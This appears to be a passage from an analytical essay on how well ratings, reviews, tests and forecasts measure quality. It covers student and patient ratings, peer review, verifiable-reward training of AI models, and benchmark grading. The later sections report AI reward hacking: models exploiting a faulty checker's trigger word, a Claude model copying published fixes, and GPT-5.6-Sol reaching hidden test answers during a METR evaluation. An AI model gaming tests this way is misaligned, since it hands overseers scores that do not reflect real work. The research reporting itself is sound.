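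In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and reported an average correlation of 0.43, which universities cited for decades as proof that the ratings work. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, found that Cohen had weighted every study equally, although more than a third had ten sections or fewer. A correlation from five sections has to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while one from 30 sections needs to be only 0.36. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to report very large correlations, and some of those in Cohen's data were above 0.90.

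Uttl and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how the correlation changed with study size and using that to calculate the correlation expected in an extremely large study. They applied the method to Cohen's data and to two later reviews.

| Review | What students rated | Original correlation | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen (1981) | Teacher overall | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
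| Cohen (1981) | Course overall | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
| Feldman (1989) | Preparation and organisation | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.21 to 0.31 |
| Feldman (1989) | Clarity | 0.56 | 0.11 | −0.15 to 0.36 |
| Clayson (2009) | Teacher overall | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.17 |

They also collected every study they could find, covering about 2,000 sections. The average correlation between ratings and learning was 0.23 before they corrected for small studies, and they concluded that no significant relationship remained afterward. They wrote in the paper's subtitle that the two "are not related".

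That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Several of the confidence intervals include a correlation of 0.3, and the corrected figure for Cohen's data on teachers is clearly above zero. The three largest studies, with 190, 119 and 85 sections, found correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09, but all three were by one team and covered economics courses. The next two largest, with 82 and 75 sections, found 0.21 and 0.29. The relationship seems to be weak and to vary between courses. Even if the correlation were 0.2, ratings would be a poor basis for deciding whom to promote, because they would account for only 4% of the variation in exam results.

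Students in most of these studies also chose their own sections. If able students seek out popular teachers, those teachers' sections will do well on the exam even if the teaching is ordinary. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided this problem by using data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Its students must also take follow-on courses, so the researchers could see how well each professor had prepared them for later work.

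Students' ratings of a professor predicted their results in that professor's course, but were poor predictors of their results in follow-on courses. In mathematics, students whose professors produced good results in the first course did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced mathematics and science professors got lower marks at first and higher marks later. Some professors may have taught what the first exam required at the expense of deeper understanding. If so, the exam marks in the multi-section studies are a doubtful measure of teaching. The Academy is unusual, though, and the same pattern may not hold where students choose their own courses.

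Students may also misjudge how much they are learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, randomly assigned physics students to a polished lecture or to a class where they worked on problems together. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test of the material but felt they had learnt less, probably because a fluent lecture is easy to follow, while solving problems makes people notice what they don't understand. The comparison covered single classes, and students might come to value the harder method over a whole course.

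### Patient satisfaction and survival

In one large study, patients who were more satisfied with their care were more likely to die. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults that recorded their satisfaction in one year and their use of health care in the next. The study also tracked deaths among 36,428 of them over an average of 3.9 years.

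The most satisfied quarter of patients had 12% higher odds of hospital admission, 9% higher spending and a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, according to The Hospitalist. Fenton told Cardiology Today (2012) that efforts to satisfy patients may do harm "if they lead to unnecessary care". A doctor who wants a good rating might order a scan or prescribe a drug because the patient asked for it.

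The main objection is that illness could affect both satisfaction and survival, a problem called *confounding*. Seriously ill people see their doctors often, may come to know and trust them, and are also more likely to die. Suppose 12% of seriously ill people die during the study and 2% of everyone else. Suppose also that 300 of 1,000 satisfied patients are seriously ill, compared with 200 of 1,000 dissatisfied patients. Then 50 satisfied patients die (36 seriously ill and 14 others), compared with 40 dissatisfied patients (24 and 16). The satisfied group has 25% more deaths, even though neither satisfaction nor the care that produced it affected anyone's survival.

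Comparing ill people only with others who are equally ill would remove the difference in this example. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases, people's own ratings of their health and their earlier health care use, among other things. When they left out people in poor health and people with three or more chronic diseases, the results for hospital admissions and spending barely changed. But two people can both have heart disease when only one is close to death, and adjusting for the diagnosis doesn't remove that difference unless the survey also records the disease's severity.

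The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. In a commentary quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the 26% increase in deaths was far larger than the 12% increase in hospital admissions. If 10% of the least satisfied people go into hospital each year and 3.5% die during the study, the most satisfied would have about 42 extra admissions and 9 extra deaths per 1,000 people over 3.9 years. For unnecessary hospital care to cause those deaths, more than one in five of the extra admissions would have to be fatal. Unnecessary drugs could also do harm, but differences in illness seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

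According to The PCC, critics cited other studies in which higher satisfaction went with better outcomes, including fewer deaths in hospital. These studies can have the opposite problem, because a well-run hospital may have both kinder staff and better surgeons. Patients would then be right that their hospital was good, but the kindness wouldn't be the reason more of them survived. Neither kind of study assigns satisfaction at random, so neither can show what would happen if doctors tried harder to please patients.

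The reliability of patients' ratings also depends on what the survey asks. Ron Hays, who works on patient surveys, argues that patients are the best source on whether staff communicated well, treated them with respect and gave them access to care. He says surveys add to technical measures of quality instead of replacing them. A patient can accurately report that a doctor listened without knowing whether the doctor chose the right drug. In the 2014 financial year, such surveys made up 30% of the performance score in an American programme that linked hospitals' payments to quality. A hospital that raised this part of its score by prescribing whatever patients wanted, instead of by being more courteous, would not have earned the money honestly.

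### Peer review, citations and replication

Scientific reviewers are experts, and they often have weeks to read a paper. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice tested whether two groups of them reach the same decision. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the organisers randomly split their reviewers into two committees and sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers they both finished judging.

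Most papers are rejected, so this figure makes the committees look more consistent than they were. If each committee had accepted 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. The real committees did better than that, but not by a wide margin. Either committee would have rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 on a larger scale, and the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the figure falls to 16% if certain borderline decisions count as agreement. The committees agreed much less about which papers were outstanding. One committee chose 29 papers for the conference's highest categories and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

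These experiments measure how much a decision depends on who makes it, but they don't show whether either committee was right. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* followed the 2014 papers for seven years and compared their review scores with how often other researchers cited them. Scores and citations were not correlated among accepted papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. The paper concludes that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at recognizing which papers were good.

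The lack of a correlation among accepted papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and correlations shrink when scores cover a narrow range. Similarly, if a university admitted only applicants with top marks, those marks would predict little about who did best there, even if they were an excellent way to choose applicants.

Citations are also judgments, so comparing review scores with citations means comparing two sets of opinions. A scientist who cites a paper thinks it is worth mentioning, perhaps because the topic is fashionable or the author is famous. A reviewer who cared only about whether a result was true might therefore give high scores to papers that few people cite.

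*Replication*, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result, comes closer to ground truth. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used 80 replication studies to compare how often papers that replicated and papers that didn't were cited. Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’* reports that the papers that didn't replicate were cited an average of 16 more times a year. In the journals *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was between 38 and 44 citations a year.

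The figures for *Nature* and *Science* compare only eight failed papers with 13 successful ones, so one or two famous papers could account for much of the gap. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original result was false, since the second study may have been too small or done differently. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* reports that an earlier analysis, from 2020, found that failed papers spread through the literature "as quickly as replicating papers". It is safer to conclude that a paper's citations don't show whether its result will hold up than that unreliable papers generally get more citations.

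Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that experts can predict quite well which papers will replicate, so they ask why journals accept papers that probably won't. They suggest, as reported in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. If so, reviewers may have known the risk and accepted the papers anyway. Training them to recognise unreliable results would then make little difference, but asking them to rate separately how interesting a paper is and how likely it is to replicate might help.

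### Do better conditions make verdicts more accurate?

People probably give better verdicts when they can observe the outcome, find out when they were wrong, and gain nothing by approving. The four fields are only a limited test of this, because none meets all three conditions.

| Evaluators | Can they observe the outcome when they judge? | Do they find out later whether they were right? | Who gains from approval? |
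|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Partly: they use the product but seldom try its rivals | Sometimes, if it breaks | Sellers, who may pay for reviews |
| Students | Partly: they usually give ratings before their final grades | They see their grades, but not how they would have done with another teacher | Teachers |
| Patients | Not for survival | Hardly ever | Doctors and hospitals |
| Scientific reviewers | No: replication comes later, if at all | Rarely | Authors |

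The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable either. The shoppers' 57% and the students' corrected correlations can go on roughly the same scale, and both suggest a weak relationship. The 26% difference in the risk of death doesn't fit that scale, particularly if illness explains most of it. The NeurIPS disagreement rates need a different scale because they compare verdicts with other verdicts. Ranking the four fields by accuracy would mostly reflect which outcomes researchers happened to choose.

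Comparisons within a field are more useful than comparisons between fields. Carrell and West's results support the idea that ratings predict an outcome better when the raters can observe it, because the same students' ratings predicted results in the current course better than in later ones. But the later courses had different teachers and material, which would weaken any prediction.

None of these studies tested feedback directly. Experience should give people some feedback, but it can also make their ratings harder to compare. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, write that experienced buyers tend to choose better products, expect more and rate more strictly. A very good product that attracts such buyers could therefore get a lower average rating than a mediocre one that attracts beginners, even if each buyer judges well by their own standards.

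There is clearer evidence that ratings can do harm when the raters stand to gain from a good rating. The British consumer organisation Which? asked people to choose between products, including some it had labelled "Don't Buy" because they did so badly in its laboratory tests. BEUC's *Fake reviews can mislead people into choosing poor-quality products* reports that 10.5% of people chose a "Don't Buy" product when there were no fake reviews, 16.3% when star ratings were inflated, and 23.1% when there was fake review text as well. With a banner warning about fake reviews, the share was still 19%. The experiment measured how dishonest ratings affect shoppers, not how accurate honest ratings are. Students and patients usually gain nothing by giving good ratings, yet their ratings predict exam results and survival poorly.

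To separate these conditions, researchers would have to keep the evaluators and the outcome the same and change one thing at a time. A journal could tell a random half of its reviewers which of the papers they accepted had later failed to replicate, then check whether those reviewers chose more reliable papers than the others did the following year.

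## Targets set by tests and outcomes

Some questions don't need a reviewer's verdict. Running a program shows what it does, a proof checker can test every step of a proof, and anyone can compare an election forecast with the result. Scoring against facts like these avoids the bias of evaluators who like long answers or flattery. But a test may cover only part of what people want, and a single outcome may depend heavily on luck.

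### Training on answers that software can check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with software that checks answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For a maths problem, software compared the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming problem, it ran the program on a set of tests. In the simplest version of this method, a correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. DeepSeek added a reward for using the required format.

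Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the others less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right.

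R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without anyone rating its reasoning. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable and the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek also used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that longer training with reward models could lead to *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted.

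By October 2026, training on checkable results was "the dominant post-training recipe", according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists maths, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable tasks. The method is much less useful for comforting messages or career advice, because software has nothing to check the answer against.

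### Mistakes in the checker

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. Simple maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, 7–14% of them in maths and 42–65% in general science. At least 99% of the maths answers they accept are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found a 41-point difference in reliability between widely used maths checkers, caused mostly by how they handle spaces.

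Program tests tend to err by passing faulty programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement. If somebody translated the original problem into that statement wrongly, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

Random errors in a checker can do surprisingly little harm. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours correct answers. The difference of 0.7 is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were right. But another model's performance collapsed when they reversed 30%.

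Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. A mistake that is rare before training can become common because training rewards it. Overoptimisation can therefore happen without a reward model or a human rater.

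### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Software projects usually need code that works and that other people can maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic tests with this broader standard. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests written for the original human solutions 38% of the time.

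METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to add to its project. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with 42 minutes for all 15. Passing the tests therefore indicated useful progress but not finished work. The sample was very small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects themselves.

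A larger comparison by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The changes covered 95 problems from three projects, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, about half the changes that passed the tests would have failed review.

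Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke existing code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had missed errors as well as poor style. The adjusted gap varied from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after criticism, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest models in the study are from 2025, so its rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

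Replacing one set of tests with another may not close the gap between passing the tests and solving the task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected good solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones.

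Leading models' scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Looking up answers may explain some of these passes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of one Claude model's successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the published fix. Looking up a fix could be sensible in ordinary work, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle a bug that nobody has fixed.

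Looking up an answer can also break the rules of a test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6-Sol in June, the model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task as instructed. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measure of the model's ability. It found the cheating by examining how the model had passed, since the test results alone wouldn't have revealed it.

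### When one outcome is mostly luck

Forecasters usually can't influence the events they forecast, but a single event can still be a poor test of skill. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster says 5%, another says 40%, and the event happens. Under Brier's rule, the first forecaster's penalty is (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90, and the second's is (0.40 − 1)², or 0.36, so the second forecaster gets the smaller penalty despite making the worse forecast.

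The scoring rule is working as intended here, since it guarantees only that honest forecasts do best on average. The 5% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.05 and the 40% forecast 0.17. After 20 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being ahead. But if the worse forecaster says 10% instead of 40%, that chance is 26% after 20 questions and still about 13% after 100. It can therefore take many more outcomes to tell two good forecasters apart than to identify a very bad one.

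More questions don't help separate skill from luck if the same event decides them all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions about American politics that depend on an evenly balanced election. If 100 questions all turn on who wins, a careful forecaster says 50% each time and has an average penalty of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with 90% confidence has an average penalty of 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the election. The gambler's expected penalty is worse, at 0.41, but the gambler beats the careful forecaster half the time, so a contest that rewards only first place encourages gambling.

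### Scoring forecasts against the best forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, propose scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts instead of the event itself. The name stands for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd". To score one person's forecast on one question, the general version of the method:

1. sets aside that person's forecasts and that question;
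2. uses the outcomes of the other questions to learn which combination of the remaining people's forecasts is most accurate;
3. applies that combination to their forecasts on the original question to get a target;
4. gives the person a penalty equal to the squared distance between their forecast and the target.

The researchers prefer the version that averages the forecasts from the most accurate few per cent of people. If these people said 4%, 5% and 9% in the earlier example, the average would be 6%.

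| Target | Penalty for saying 5% | Penalty for saying 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The event, which happened | 0.9025 | 0.3600 |
| The true chance, 5% | 0 | 0.1225 |
| WOMAC's target, 6% | 0.0001 | 0.1156 |

WOMAC ranks the better forecaster first without anyone knowing the true probability, but it needs many other forecasters. If these two were the only forecasters, each would be the other's target and they would get the same score.

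Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on two past competitions with yes-or-no questions. One had 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, and the other had 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored people on 5 to 40 questions, then checked how well those scores predicted the same people's accuracy on 10 others. In both competitions, WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores did. The method worked about as well with 100 forecasters as with all 1,683.

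The final check used real outcomes, so WOMAC wasn't just identifying people who agreed with the crowd. But the competitions had already finished, so the tests can't show how people would behave if they knew about the new scoring. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium when the organiser knows the true chances, but they don't prove this for WOMAC itself. They argue that forecasters have little reason to guess at popular opinion, because the target comes from people with good records. Surrogate scoring rules also use other people's forecasts, but don't require outcomes to determine which forecasters to trust.

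Like reciprocal scoring, WOMAC can penalise someone who knows more than everybody else. If the forecaster who said 40% had found strong evidence that the others missed, the target would still be 6%. In the general version, the outcome of that question wouldn't change the target. WOMAC also doesn't solve the election problem, because the gamblers who guessed the winner would have the best records on the other questions and would supply the target. WOMAC's theory assumes that the questions are independent.

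### Grading against written criteria

A target can also combine tests with expert judgment. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 programming tasks from the AI company Cognition. For each task, maintainers wrote the criteria a change would have to meet before they accepted it. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, other software checks whether it changes only what it should, and a language model uses the maintainers' criteria to judge qualities such as readability.

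A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. In one task, a model had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. Users would have seen the right message, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, so the solution failed.

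The maintainers checked the grading for errors by writing a bad solution that might pass and a good but unusual one that might fail. They spent more than 40 hours on each task. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but the company is comparing its own benchmark with one that turned out to have many broken tasks.

Written criteria make a judge's reasons easier to check, but they can leave out something important, and a more accurate judge can't make up for that. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models on written criteria for medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge largely avoided this problem. Yet when judges compared whole answers without the criteria, they still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

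### Checking verdicts on items with known answers

An organiser who has to rely on evaluators' verdicts can measure how often they are wrong by paying somebody to establish the facts about a random sample of items, then comparing the verdicts with those facts. The evaluators shouldn't know which items are in the sample, or they may take more care over them. This differs from sending a random sample of questions to a trusted judge, because here the organiser is checking the judge.

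If the sample contains both good and bad items, the organiser can also correct the overall acceptance rate:

share of good items = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (share of good items accepted − false positive rate).

METR's 47 human-written changes, of which maintainers accepted 68%, were a partial check of this kind. In METR's example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, and dividing by 0.68 corrects this to 50%. That calculation assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the corrected figure would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%. To measure that rate, METR would have needed changes known to be bad. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 points because it is based on only 47 changes. Even if maintainers never accepted a bad change, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

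Occasional checks may measure errors well without stopping a model from exploiting those errors. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, using an accurate checker at every tenth training step only slowed the damage from a faulty checker. Preventing collapse required an accurate check every second step. In another experiment, a model learnt from correct answers for 20% of the problems and from its own majority answers for the rest. This prevented collapse when researchers chose the 20% carefully, but not when they picked it at random. Random samples are best for estimating an error rate, but a developer who wants to prevent errors may need to check where they are most likely.

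### Choosing a target

A test or outcome can serve as the target only if someone can observe the relevant fact in time. Nobody can do that for career advice, so the practical target is the judgment of an informed person, preferably one who has seen the consequences of similar advice.

An available test may still be less useful than a verdict if it covers too little of what people want. Suppose a test perfectly measures one part of quality, which accounts for half the variation, and the other half is independent of it. The test then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, the same as the very large crowd with a shared bias in the simple model of verdicts. Picking the best of ten answers by either target improves quality equally. The crowd's verdict is the better target if the test covers only a quarter of the variation, which lowers the test's correlation to 0.5, and the test is better if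 it covers three quarters, which raises its correlation to 0.87.

There also need to be enough outcomes to separate skill from luck. If a good surgeon loses 2% of patients and a poor one loses 4%, a single operation by each will have the same result 94% of the time. Experts who watch the operations could learn more from them. After a thousand comparable operations each, the expected difference is 20 deaths, which is much harder to dismiss as luck. WOMAC suits the cases in between, with some outcomes and many competent forecasters but too few questions to rank the forecasters reliably.

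The kind of error a test makes matters more when a developer trains harder against it. A strict checker that rejects some correct answers can be safer than a lenient judge that accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, because a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that earn rewards. An experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi found that wrongly accepting answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting them, even when the errors were random. The model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances, 16.0 when most were false rejections, and 20.8 when there were no errors. For heavy training, a developer should prefer a test that is hard to exploit and keep a separate measure out of training, such as maintainers' reviews of a random sample. If the test score keeps rising while the reviews get worse, the developer should stop training and fix the test.
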